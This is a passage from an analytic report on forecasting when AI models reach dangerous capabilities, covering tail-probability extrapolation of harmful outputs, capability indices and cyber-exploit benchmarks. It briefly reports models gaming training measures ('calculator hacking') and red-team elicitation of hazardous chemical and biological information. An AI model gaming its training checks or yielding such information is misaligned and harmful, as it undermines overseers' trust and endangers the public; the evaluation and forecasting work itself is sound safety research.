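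Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, one in a hundred has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶ and one in a thousand at least 10⁻⁴. With this tenfold increase in queries, the exponent shrinks by a third, from −6 to −4. If the pattern continues, one query in 10,000 will produce the behaviour at least 0.2 percent of the time, and one in 100,000 at least 1.7 percent of the time. But the forecast is sensitive to the few highest values. If the second measurement were 10^(−4.5) instead of 10⁻⁴, the forecast for one query in 100,000 would fall from 1.7 percent to 0.3 percent.

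Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries, an extrapolation of up to about three orders of magnitude. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time, and 86 percent of the time when they extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000.

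The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so the forecasts that were off by more than a factor of ten must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Many of these misses would have had little practical effect, because the probabilities were tiny and the average absolute error was under two percentage points. The method underestimated the risk 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ten.

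Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed sentence, which takes little compute but misses other wordings of the same information. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled complete responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a key term. Their forecasts of whether any query would succeed more than half the time were right in 75 percent of cases.

#### Queries the test didn't include

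These results come from tests whose evaluation queries and later queries had the same source. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers may adapt their queries to the model. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives the example of a model that is likely to misbehave on one prompt in a hundred million. A test of a million prompts will probably contain none of these prompts, but ten billion prompts from users will contain about a hundred. A line fitted to the other prompts can't predict how the model will respond to these.

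Schwarzer and Niekum applied the method to real user prompts marked as toxic, measuring the chance that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecasts were too low for all eleven models they tried. In one example, which they chose for its large error, a forecast from 250 prompts to 2,050 was 1.8 orders of magnitude too low. They propose training the model until its worst failures become predictable. In two artificial settings, this reduced the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60. A developer could do the same for misbehaviour in its own models, but not in models trained elsewhere.

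The probability of a rare behaviour is also only defined for a given population of prompts. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate such probabilities in stages. They keep the prompts that come closest to the behaviour, generate similar ones and repeat. If each stage keeps one prompt in ten, a behaviour that takes three stages to reach has a probability of about one in a thousand. The method needs as few as 200 evaluations, but its estimates of how often models produce extremely long or repetitive responses varied substantially with how the researchers generated the first prompts. They describe the results as reference measures for comparing models, not as estimates of how often users will see the behaviour.

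Many of these experiments also measured whether a model's refusals hold, which is different from what the model can do. A model may be able to answer a request that it refuses 9,999 times out of 10,000. For this reason, capability tests often remove the safeguards, which makes a success rate near zero more likely to reflect a lack of ability.

### From more attempts to the next model

Estimates of pass@k and forecasts of the riskiest queries both predict what will happen when people use an existing model more. They don't predict what the next model will do, which is the question developers mostly face.

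*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI forecasts the rate at which an unreleased model will misbehave. The company takes past conversations with an older model, stops each one at a user's message and has the new model write the next reply. The rate of misbehaviour in these replies is the forecast. Across 20 kinds of misbehaviour and three releases, the forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates OpenAI later measured.

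For GPT-5.4, however, they were no better overall than assuming the previous model's rates would continue, partly because many rates hardly changed. The method also requires a finished or nearly finished model, so it can inform a release decision but can't give a developer months of warning before training.

Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, come closer to joining the two kinds of forecast. They measured pass@k for Pythia models, an open family of eight sizes, on school and competition mathematics. For each number of attempts k, they fitted the formula

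−log(pass@k) = E + A/C^α,

where C is training compute and E, A and α can change with k. On the school problems, the curve for single attempts levelled off at a pass rate of about 14 percent. With a hundred or more attempts, the fitted ceiling disappeared and extra compute improved the results more quickly. A forecaster who looked only at single attempts would have concluded that larger models of this kind would soon stop improving.

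The researchers then hid the results of the model with the most compute and predicted them from models with less. Forecasts for 1 or 100 attempts were reliable only when they included a model with at least about 1/100 of the target's compute. For 10,000 attempts, the threshold was about 1/30, and the relative errors were larger. Those errors may not be serious, because −log(pass@k) is small when success is common. If the true pass rate is 95 percent, a 100 percent overestimate of the logarithm means predicting about 90 percent. The evidence covers only two sets of mathematics problems and one family of old models, which lack the later training that produces today's agents.

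Truong and colleagues also applied item response theory to the laws for compute and attempts. Their approach suggests how rare successes might give advance notice of a better model. In the earlier example with a slope of 4, ten times as many attempts revealed the first success about seven months sooner. On a very hard task, ten attempts by today's model would therefore be about as likely to produce a success as one attempt by the model of seven months later.

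Claude Opus 4.6's two early Firefox exploits were rare successes of this sort. But the length of the warning depends on the slope, which forecasters seldom know for a dangerous task. With a slope of 8, ten attempts would give three and a half months' warning instead of seven. A new training method could also raise the success rate on one task far more than on others, which would make the calculation invalid.

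### How elicitation moves the tail

A model's chance of success also depends on its prompts, tools and computing budget. Angell and colleagues found that rewording a request, without trying to defeat the safeguards, could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. An estimate for one wording is therefore a poor guide to what users will find.

Suppose better elicitation multiplies the odds of success on every task by five. If the model solved a task half the time, its success rate rises to 83 percent, which any tester would notice. If it solved a task 0.1 percent of the time, its success rate rises to only 0.5 percent, but the chance of at least one success in 500 attempts goes from 39 to 92 percent. On the earlier scale, with a slope of 4 and one unit of progress a year, the improvement equals about five months of progress, so a forecaster who predicted the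 underlying model perfectly but didn't account for better elicitation could still be that late.

Token budgets, tools and later training all had such effects in the cyber tests described earlier. GPT-5.5 reliably solved the last of AISI's longest tasks only when it had no token limit. It ran its own code on an ExploitBench flaw only when it used OpenAI's agent software. A newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones more often.

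OpenAI's simulations show that differences in the environment can greatly distort a forecast even when the model is fixed. For GPT-5.4, the largest error was in forecasting "calculator hacking", a way of gaming the measures used in training. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the later measurement was 35.2, about 21 times as many. Williams and colleagues traced most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real one, including how tools behaved. If the simulation had reproduced the real environment perfectly, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

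Extra computing power allows either longer attempts or more of them. When success is rare, attempts that use ten times as much computing power are worth making only if they succeed about ten times as often. For example, 50 long attempts at 5 percent and 500 short ones at 0.5 percent both give a 92 percent chance of at least one success. Agents often gain from longer attempts because they can learn from their mistakes. The method of Kazdan and colleagues leaves this out because it treats every attempt as independent, with the same chance of success. Results from short, separate attempts may therefore greatly underestimate what an agent can do in a long one.

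Keeping elicitation constant, as AISI does with its token cap, gives a cleaner trend, but the trend describes a weaker attacker than one using current methods. Updating elicitation shows what attackers could do now, but it mixes improvements in the model with improvements in how it is used, and an advance in either can break the trend. Developers who want both a clean trend and a current estimate would have to test each new model with both methods.

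### Long operations and rare failures

An agent that works for a long time without help has the opposite problem, because one uncorrected mistake may ruin the operation. Under the product rule, raising the agent's success rate per step from 97 to 99.9 percent increases the share of 100-step operations it finishes from 5 to 90 percent. Its average score per step rises by less than three points, in a range where many benchmarks are saturated.

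*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of reliability on tasks that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture without steam rising from them. The Google researchers wrote 544 questions in groups of four close variants and gave them to 18 models. The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try, and they succeeded at least once in every group. When the researchers required consistent success across repeated tries and variants, the average fell to 86 percent, with scores from 80.5 to 92.4 percent.

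The difference between the rates of succeeding at least once and succeeding consistently ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points across the 18 models. Models that are almost equally likely to succeed at least once can therefore differ greatly in how consistently they succeed.

These figures probably overstate how often the best models fail on ordinary easy questions, because each group grew from a question that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong in four tries. Also, 73 percent of the wrong answers involved visual perception, where additional reasoning helped much less than it did with text. An agent that works only with text might be more reliable than the average suggests, while one that has to read a screen might fail repeatedly at the same kind of step. The test consists of single questions and answers, so it doesn't measure whether an agent would notice a mistake and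 try again, which greatly raised the completion rate in the earlier 32-step example.

Rare failures are as hard to measure as rare successes. To finish half of its 1,000-step operations, an agent needs a failure rate below about 0.07 percent per step. At 95 percent confidence, a perfect score on 544 independent questions would only rule out failure rates above about 0.55 percent. Testers would need about 4,300 correct answers in a row to show, at the same confidence, that the rate was low enough.

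### When retries are enough

Whether reliability matters depends on what happens after a failure. If an agent finishes only 5 percent of its operations but can start again freely, 59 runs give it a 95 percent chance of finishing at least one. If a failure can alert a defender or use up a scarce material, the agent may not get that many runs.

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability s and fails badly enough to end the campaign with probability d. All other attempts fail harmlessly, and the attacker tries again. The chance of succeeding before the campaign ends is s/(s + d).

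| Chance of success per attempt | No risk of ending the campaign | 1% risk per attempt | 5% risk per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 100% | 33% | 9% |
| 5% | 100% | 83% | 50% |
| 50% | 100% | 98% | 91% |

If attempts carry no risk of detection, even a very unreliable model eventually succeeds, though it may need hundreds of tries. A 5 percent risk per attempt makes reliability much more important, and forecasters then have to account for the defender as well as the model.

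Somebody also has to recognise the success. If only one of 500 different answers is correct and a person can't tell which, they have a 0.2 percent chance of picking it at random. Retries help most when a program can check each result.

Finding and exploiting software flaws meets these conditions well. An attacker can work on a private copy of the program, where failures alert nobody and a working exploit is easy to recognise. One success in many attempts can therefore be enough, so an average over single attempts is a poor guide to the danger. When the attacker then uses the exploit against a defended network, a failed attempt may reveal the attack, so this second stage of the operation can require failures to be rare.

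In biology, retries are slow and expensive, and novices often can't recognise a wrong answer. A model that gives the right advice once in 500 answers would therefore be of little use to a novice, for whom the quality of a typical answer matters more than the best of many. An expert who could test the answers cheaply might still benefit.

The automation of AI research falls between these cases. Agents can run many experiments in parallel and keep the few that work, if the results are easy to check. But Anthropic's threshold concerns the overall pace of progress, or the replacement of an entire research staff, and both depend on sustained output. For much of that work, average performance may be a better measure than the best or worst result.

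## Whether general capability measures predict dangerous capabilities

Tests that closely resemble a dangerous activity tend to have few items, and forecasters learn little from them while models still fail them. A measure of general ability avoids both problems because it combines results on thousands of items, many of which current models can already solve.

To be useful for forecasting dangerous abilities, a quantity would have to pass four tests.

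1. It gives a signal before the threshold, by changing while models still lack the dangerous ability.
2. It moves smoothly with compute or time.
3. Its link to the dangerous ability is stable, so models at the same level are about equally dangerous, whoever built them.
4. The link survives new training methods.

Pretraining loss falls long before a model reaches any dangerous-capability threshold, but the pace of its decline changed abruptly in early 2026, and it hardly reflected the gains from reasoning models. An index built from benchmark scores is a stronger candidate for predicting dangerous capabilities because it covers every stage of training.

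### How researchers estimate a general index

A general index makes sense only if one number can summarize many scores. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) tested this in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* by applying principal component analysis to the scores of 77 open models on eight benchmarks. This method finds the weighted averages of scores that capture most of the differences between models. The best single average captured nearly 80 percent of the variation, and the best three together about 97 percent.

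Within a family of models trained the same way, the best average rose linearly with the logarithm of compute, but the rate differed a lot between families. Ten times as much compute raised the average by 0.52 in the Llama 2 family and by only 0.13 in the older OPT family. Compute is therefore a poor way to compare models from different developers. The general averages did better. Ruan and colleagues used them to predict accurately how well GPT-4 would do on tests of agents, based only on models weaker than GPT-3.5.

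Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) developed the statistical model behind the Epoch Capabilities Index in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. It has the same form as item response theory, but treats each benchmark as if it were a single item:

score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

Here C_m is the capability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and α_b is the slope, which determines how quickly scores rise with capability. A computer searches for the values that best fit all the known scores at once. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, only about a fifth of the possible combinations. The method can compare two models that never took the same test, provided that other models link the tests. It uses no information about dates or compute, so a steady rise in estimated capability over time comes from the scores.

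Epoch AI's scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives an example of two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes.

| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at 150 | 59% | 72% |
| Points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

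Suppose a new model scores 59 percent on WeirdML and 48 percent on ARC-AGI. The first score suggests a capability of 150 and the second 145. If the two tests are equally noisy, the combined estimate is a little under 146. It is closer to the ARC-AGI figure because a small change in capability affects the ARC-AGI score much more than the WeirdML score.

The best score on the index has risen fairly steadily, by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models. Epoch AI also publishes a 90 percent interval for the next leading model's score at each date. For early December 2026, the trend value is 168.8 and the interval is 165.2 to 175.0, or from about three months behind the trend to five months ahead of it.

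The trend has also changed. Ho and colleagues found that a forecast made in September 2024 would have underestimated progress over the following year, because reasoning models arrived just afterwards. They acknowledge choosing this date as the worst case. They also built a detector for a doubling in the pace of progress. In simulations, it usually detected a doubling within two or three months, but it also raised an alarm in 38 percent of simulations where the pace had not changed. If one period in five contained a real doubling, and the detector identified all of them, only about 40 percent of its alarms would be correct.

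### Why dangerous abilities might follow the index

The best evidence for a link is that scores on very different tests rise together, including tests of hazardous knowledge. *Safetywashing* (2024) compared models' general capability with their results on WMDP, a set of questions about knowledge useful for weapons and cyberattacks. More capable models tended to know more of this material. The paper reports this as a strong negative correlation because it reverses the WMDP scores, so that a higher score means less hazardous knowledge.

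This is not very surprising, because a test of weapons knowledge resembles the knowledge tests that go into a general measure. The laboratory trial showed that such knowledge can be far from enough for practical success. Even on question sets, general capability can predict an individual model's score only loosely, as SecureBio's mixed results for a recent model showed.

Cybersecurity offers a better check because, according to Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*, the general index contains almost no tests of it. Eight of the models that Lee and Brumley ran on ExploitBench also have a public score on the index. These models rank in the same order on the index as they do by how many of the 41 browser flaws they triggered, from Claude Haiku 4.5 (143.0 on the index, five flaws) to GPT-5.5 (158.7, 27 flaws). This would be expected if skill at attacking software were largely a by-product of better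 coding and reasoning.

The index also correlates with the length of task that models can complete. Ho and colleagues fitted a line between capability and the logarithm of METR's time horizon, using a random sample of about 60 percent of the models. The line explained 85 percent of the variation in the rest. Epoch AI estimates that five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the horizon when the index was launched. If the index rises 14 points a year, the horizon should double every 4.3 months. AISI calculated 4.2 months from METR's later results. The relationship seems to have held for software tasks well after the original fit.

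General capability measures also predicted progress on cyber tasks for a while. AISI's February estimate of 4.7 months was close to the figure for software tasks, but Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the trend AISI had estimated.

Two quantities that both rise with time will correlate across several generations of models even if neither depends on the other. Comparing models with the same general score is a harder test, and these models often differ in their specific abilities. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found that, in most generations, Anthropic's models have done better on software engineering and worse on mathematics than their general scores imply. Similarly, Ho and colleagues found that Claude models scored higher than predicted on a coding benchmark, and Google's models did so on a benchmark that uses images.

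Developers choose what to train for, so the general level at which a dangerous ability appears may differ between companies. Specialised models are an extreme case. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model can score low on the index despite being very capable within its domain. A forecaster who watched only general scores could miss a dangerous biology model.

### Six ways to forecast an agent's score

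In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025), Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues tested whether a general capability measure improves forecasts of benchmark scores. They used either a model's training compute or its release date to predict scores directly, or to predict the general measure, which they then converted into a score.

The researchers tried two general measures, the leading component from Ruan and colleagues' method and the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where users see answers from two models and choose the better one. They hid the results of newer models and used each measure to predict the best scores on six benchmarks. The table shows the typical error in percentage points.

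| | Starting from compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| Directly to the score | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through the Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through the leading component | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Using a general capability measure as an intermediate step reduced the error by about a third when the forecast started from the release date. Krajewski and colleagues had found that an intermediate step made forecasts worse, but all their models came from one laboratory. A general measure probably helps more when it has to account for differences between many developers. The comparison includes few leading models, and some test periods lasted only two months, so small differences in the table mean little.

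For their real forecasts, the researchers used release date to predict a model's Elo rating, then used that rating to predict its score. They chose Elo because leading models nearly always had a public rating. They forecast early 2026 results on SWE-bench Verified, a test in which agents fix bugs in real software. The abstract gives 54 percent for agents with simple software around the model and 87 percent for the best available agents, while a summary elsewhere in the paper gives 55 and 85 percent.

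Anthropic measured Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, at about 81 percent, which was among the highest results at the turn of the year. The forecast for the best agents was therefore four to six points too high, an error of one to three months at the pace the forecast implied. The lower forecast is harder to check because it assumed a set-up limited to 50 messages and 2 million tokens.

The same method did much worse in cybersecurity. On Cybench, a collection of 40 capture-the-flag tasks, it predicted that the best agents would score 66 percent in January 2026 and 90 percent around December 2026. The 95 percent interval for the second date ran from April 2026 to April 2029. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had solved all 35 of the tasks it ran, in each of ten attempts. Anthropic left out the other five for technical reasons, and a model that failed all five would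 have scored 87.5 percent on the full set. Even so, the result came about eight months before the predicted date, at the early edge of the interval.

The researchers had expected an error in this direction. Apollo Research warns in its summary that the method didn't account for models that use more computing power while answering, and that some of the team thought the estimates were too conservative. The researchers had also noted that much less effort had gone into eliciting good results on Cybench than on SWE-bench Verified. Both benchmarks are averages over many tasks, so the difference had little to do with all-or-nothing thresholds. Both forecasts used the same general measure, but its link to cyber scores was less well established.

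### The size of the Mythos surprise

In June 2026 Epoch AI measured how far Mythos Preview was ahead of the trend in cyber capabilities. It combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into an index, using the same equation as the general index. Scores on the cyber index had risen in a straight line since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of that line (90 percent interval: 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months). Much of Mythos Preview's lead came from the exploit tests and cyber ranges described earlier.

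In April, before ExploitBench and ExploitGym came out, nobody could have derived the seven-month figure from the available test results. Many of the tests first used to compare Mythos Preview with GPT-5.5 were close to saturation, and the two models looked about equal.

The size of the surprise also depends on the version of Mythos Preview. An early checkpoint was very close to GPT-5.5 in cyber ability, but the version Anthropic gave its partners in April was much stronger. This explains some of the disagreement at the time. The blog post *How good is Mythos?* found that Mythos Preview's score on a Microsoft benchmark was almost exactly what the trend predicted, but according to Epoch, that score came from the early checkpoint. The benchmark also measures defensive work, unlike most of the others.

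The index mainly measures the ability to exploit a known flaw, whereas OpenAI's Critical threshold also requires finding unknown ones. Epoch was unsure how much Mythos Preview had advanced at finding them. In April 2026, 21 notable organisations reported 142 percent more serious vulnerabilities than their 2025 average, and in May they reported 262 percent more. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for such searches, so much of the rise could have come from more searching. In curl, which is widely used and heavily audited, the model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The lead in finding flaws may therefore have been well under seven months, though nobody has measured it.

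Epoch's method can reveal a sudden jump in cyber ability, but it would also miss a slow divergence from general ability. It rescales the cyber index to rise at the same overall pace as the general index, so the two lines would have the same slope even if cyber ability had been growing faster for years.

### Whether the general index jumped too

If the general index had jumped as much as cyber capability did, the surprise would have come only from a failed forecast of general progress. The link between general and cyber capability would still have held.

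Mythos Preview has no score on Epoch's public index, but the closely related Claude Fable 5 does. Anthropic describes Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as two configurations of one model, with extra safeguards on Fable 5. Mythos 5 is only modestly better than Mythos Preview on cyber tests. Fable 5 scored 162.5 in June, when the trend was at 162.0, so it was about two weeks ahead. GPT-5.5 Pro was a little over a month ahead in April. Epoch fitted the trend to these same models, which pulls the line towards them. If Mythos Preview had already reached Fable 5's level in April, its lead in general capability would have been about two and a half months.

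Anthropic's version of the index showed a larger jump. It uses about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Progress after the breakpoint was 1.86 to 4.3 times as fast as before it, depending on which of three earlier models the company used as the breakpoint. Anthropic later put Mythos Preview 5.8 points above a trend of 13.6 points a year, or about five months ahead.

Anthropic cautions that the result is sensitive to the choice of benchmarks, and that few of them were hard enough to measure the model precisely. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis on a forecasting blog, considers whether the jump was the start of a faster trend. It notes that internal benchmarks may have exaggerated the jump, and that a larger model may have caused it, which would make it temporary. Claude Opus 4.7, released nine days after the announcement of Mythos Preview, was only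 a point above the old trend. Anthropic still tracked the index in its July assessment of Claude Opus 5.

The general lead was therefore somewhere between two and a half and five months, compared with seven months in cybersecurity. Epoch's interval is wide enough that the two leads could be equal. The figures are too uncertain to put a number on the gap, but a general advance probably accounts for a large part of the unexpected lead in cybersecurity.

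The ExploitBench results show more clearly where the general index stops being useful. The table compares Mythos Preview's results with a straight line through the eight weaker models, extended to a general score of 162.5. This comparison assumes that Mythos Preview has the same general score as Fable 5.

| Number of flaws, out of 41 | Predicted from the general index | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
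| Triggered the fault | 34 | 37 |
| Gained some control inside the sandbox | 19 | 35 |
| Ran its own code | 0 | 18 |

The general index's prediction is good for the easiest stage, about half the true number for the middle stage, and useless for the outcome an attacker wants, which is to use a flaw to run their own code. None of the eight models had done this for any flaw, so there was no relationship to extrapolate. The index had been rising all along, but a forecaster could not have known at what level models would begin to succeed.

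GPT-6 Astra is a second case. Irregular found that it solved 86 of 226 FrontierCyber challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. On the day Astra was released, Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, quoted a general index from the testing company Artificial Analysis that scored the two models equally. Six days later, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Astra had gained six points on GPT-5.6 Sol. Anyone who relied on the first figure would have expected no advance in cyber ability, although the number of solved challenges had more than doubled. When a developer has to decide about a new model, a general index can be uncertain by as much as the difference between two generations of models.

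### Is an error of seven months large?

Frontier Model Forum's *The AI Security Landscape* argues that the cyber abilities of Mythos and GPT-5.5 follow a longstanding trend rather than an unexpected jump. The Forum represents AI developers, who have an interest in appearing to have progress under control, but the claim is defensible. Someone who had known the slope of the cyber trend in early 2025 would have expected Mythos Preview's level around November 2026, and it came in April. That is a good forecast for a government deciding whether to train more security staff or pass a law, because such plans take years and would have been much the same with either date.

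Mythos Preview was also unusual. People studied its lead because it was so large. Most models are closer to the trend, so the average error is surely less than seven months.

Developers, however, need to know whether a particular model will cross a threshold. OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra between 5 February and 3 September 2026, a span of about seven months, so a forecast that is off by seven months can put the crossing four models too late. The average error is also the wrong one to consider, because the first model to cross a threshold is more likely than others to be ahead of the trend.

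Suppose a developer expects its models to cross a dangerous-capability threshold in seven months, and its forecasts have a standard deviation of five months. The chance of crossing the threshold is about 16 percent for a model due in two months, 27 percent for one due in four months, and 42 percent for one due in six. The developer can see the risk growing, but the forecast doesn't change clearly from no to yes at any particular model.

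A developer could still use the forecast to decide when to start work on safeguards. If the safeguards take six months to build, and the developer wants a 90 percent chance of having them ready in time, it should start about a year before the expected crossing. On average, they would then be ready six months early. That may be acceptable for better monitoring or tighter security. It would be much harder to accept for a halt in development, which OpenAI's policy can require at the Critical level.

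## Whether measures closer to the dangerous task predict better

A general index couldn't show when models would first run their own code through a browser flaw, because no earlier model had done it. Researchers have tried to get closer to such tasks by counting extremely rare successes, training small models on the task itself, estimating the task's difficulty from many models' results, or combining forecasts of its parts. The four tests from the previous section apply here too. A measure should give an early signal, move smoothly, have a stable link to the danger, and keep that link under new training methods.

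*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a 2025 survey, cites a finding that abilities which appear suddenly are harder to predict than others but not entirely unpredictable.

### Counting very rare successes

A model that fails ten attempts in a row may still succeed once in 50,000 attempts. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, measured success rates this low with a procedure called PassUntil. A tester collects answers to a question until r of them, usually one or two, pass an automatic check. If that takes K answers, the estimated success rate is r/K. The tester stops after about 100,000 answers if too few have passed.

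The researchers trained two series of models with 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters. They assumed that the success rate follows

success rate = exp(−c × N^(−α)),

where N is the number of parameters and c and α are fitted constants. They fitted this curve to each question separately, used the loss on the correct answer to help with the hardest questions, and predicted the results of the largest model from the smaller ones.

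| Test | Predicted | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Programming, first series | 5.99% | 5.99% |
| Programming, second series | 4.40% | 4.28% |
| Working out dates | 0.35% | 0.35% |
| Naming films from emojis | 0.31% | 0.26% |

The paper's abstract highlights the first result, which was off by only 0.05 percent of the measured value. The last was off by 19 percent, which is still a good prediction for a success rate of about one in 400. But the extrapolation was short, since the target model had only 1.6 times as many parameters as the largest model in the fit, which had 1.5 billion, and took about 2.6 times as much compute.

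Results were less regular on eight other tasks, which required models to follow deliberately unnatural patterns. On five of them, the success rate rose faster than the formula allows, so extending the early trend would have predicted success later than it occurred. On the other three, one or two of the smallest models never succeeded in 100,000 attempts.

Hu and colleagues proved that this acceleration can't be explained by tasks requiring several steps. If every step follows the formula, the whole chain improves more and more slowly relative to it, because progress increasingly depends on the hardest step. Having several ways to solve the same task has the opposite effect, because the fastest-improving way eventually accounts for most of the successes. A curve that assumes two ways fitted the results better, although the researchers tested this explanation only loosely. If it is correct,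 cyberattacks would be harder to forecast, because an attacker can usually choose among several routes.

Krajewski and colleagues later extended the method to repeated attempts. They fitted one formula covering both training compute and the number of attempts, and it predicted programming results for training runs larger than those used in the fit. Models trained with more compute gained more from extra attempts. A forecaster who assumes that a hundred attempts will help the next model only as much as today's would therefore underestimate the next model.

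Schaeffer and colleagues measured the probability a model gives to a prewritten correct solution, which doesn't require the model to have solved anything. On school mathematics, the constants linking this probability to pass@k were stable even when the fit used models with 100,000 times less compute than the target. The constants in the compute-based formula were stable only when the fit included models within a factor of about 100 of the target's compute. But the final forecasts were no more accurate overall, and the advantage in stability largely disappeared on competition mathematics. A forecaster would also need to predict the probability for a model that doesn't exist yet.

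Counting rare successes gives an early signal if attempts are cheap and a program can check them. A single software exploit may meet those conditions, but a complete attack on a network probably doesn't, because 100,000 attempts at AISI's price of $85 a run would cost $8.5 million. The tester measures the dangerous task itself, so the link to the danger is unusually direct. It is unknown whether that link would hold under new training methods, because the models in each of these experiments shared a training recipe. Post-training could raise a success rate from one in 100,000 to one in ten without changing the formula's inputs.

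### Training small models on the task

Fine-tuning is further training on examples of a particular task. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) found that fine-tuning lets weaker models do tasks that would otherwise require stronger ones. With more examples, even weaker models could do the tasks.

They turned this into a forecast in three steps. First, they fine-tuned saved versions of a small model on different numbers of examples. For each number D, they found the pretraining loss at which scores began to rise above chance. Then they fitted the curve

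E(D) = k × (log D)^α + C,

where E is that loss and k, α and C are constants. Finally, they extended the curve down to the handful of examples that a user might put in an ordinary prompt. The result is the loss at which a model should start to succeed without fine-tuning.

The researchers fitted the curve to versions of a model with 3 billion parameters and checked it on models with 7 and 13 billion. It worked on all four tests, but the amount of warning varied. On general knowledge and school mathematics, they could predict success from models trained with about a quarter of the compute needed to succeed. On common-sense questions and judgments of grammar, they needed models trained with about half. If a developer's largest training runs grew fourfold a year, that would give about a year's notice on the first two tests and six or seven months at most on the other two.

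The researchers counted a forecast as correct if it was within 0.1 of the true loss. Losses on different text aren't directly comparable, but the loss on OpenAI's code data recently fell by 0.156 a year, and at that pace an error of 0.1 equals nearly eight months of progress. Many of the errors were much smaller.

Snell and colleagues also applied the method to APPS, a set of hard programming problems. The largest Llama 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, solved 0.16 percent of them. They forecast that models of this family would begin to succeed at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. They had no larger Llama 2 model to test the forecast on.

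The method does give a signal before models succeed, which is the hardest of the four tests to pass. However, the loss at which it predicts success can change with the training data. A second version of the same open model family, trained on different text, began to succeed on general-knowledge questions at a higher loss than the first. The method correctly predicted which version would succeed first, so a developer could repeat the procedure whenever its data changed. All the models were ordinary pretrained ones, and nobody has shown that such a forecast would hold for models that go through extensive reinforcement learning.

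A bigger problem for dangerous capabilities is that fine-tuning may help less when an agent has to combine many skills, as the researchers acknowledge. Fine-tuning also requires examples of the task, which are plentiful for known software flaws but don't exist for an attack that nobody has invented. And the experiment deliberately makes a small model better at something harmful, so the developer then has to secure it.

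### Estimating difficulty from other models' results

Item response theory puts task difficulty and model ability on one scale, where a model succeeds half the time at a task whose difficulty equals its ability. A forecaster who knows a task's difficulty, models' current ability and how fast that ability is rising can estimate when models will reach that success rate. But the scale has no natural units, and testers can't place a new task on it until they have some models' results.

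Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE*, connected the scale to the time people need. They fitted difficulties and abilities to results from several benchmarks, then compared the difficulties with METR's measurements of human time. The relationship was close to

log(human time) = slope × difficulty + constant,

which explained 81 percent of the variation. Each extra unit of difficulty corresponded to about 2.26 times as much human time. With this line, the researchers could estimate how long people would take on a new task from models' results alone.

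The researchers could estimate task difficulty without a complete set of results. They had results for only about half of the possible combinations of model and task, and when they removed 70 percent of those, the new difficulty estimates still had a correlation of 0.94 with the original ones. They also estimated that the length of task the best model completes half the time had doubled about every six months, to roughly two hours.

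A check on the hacking tasks in Cybench is more relevant to dangerous capabilities. The estimated times were within a factor of two of the fastest human team's time for 92 percent of tasks, but the estimates explained only 45 percent of the variation in those teams' times. If the doubling time is six months, an estimate that is off by a factor of two shifts the predicted date when models can do a task by six months.

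But Liu and colleagues left out every Cybench task that no model had solved, because they could not reliably estimate its difficulty. The models' failures show that such a task is hard but put no upper limit on its difficulty. BRIDGE therefore gives no early signal for the tasks that matter most to a forecaster watching for a first success.

One way around this is to ask experts how long an unsolved task would take a person, then read its difficulty off the line. AISI's range The Last Ones allows a rough check of this method. AISI estimates that the range would take an expert 20 hours, ten times the two-hour horizon of the best models in late 2025. That increase takes 3.3 doublings, or 20 months, so the method predicts a 50 percent completion rate in the summer of 2027. Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, finished three of ten runs. A newer checkpoint finished six, so the forecast would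 have been about a year too late.

That isn't entirely the method's fault, since a range without active defenders may have been easier for agents than one would expect from its human time. But a forecaster would have had the same problem with any unsolved task, because nobody could have checked how well its human time predicted its difficulty for models.

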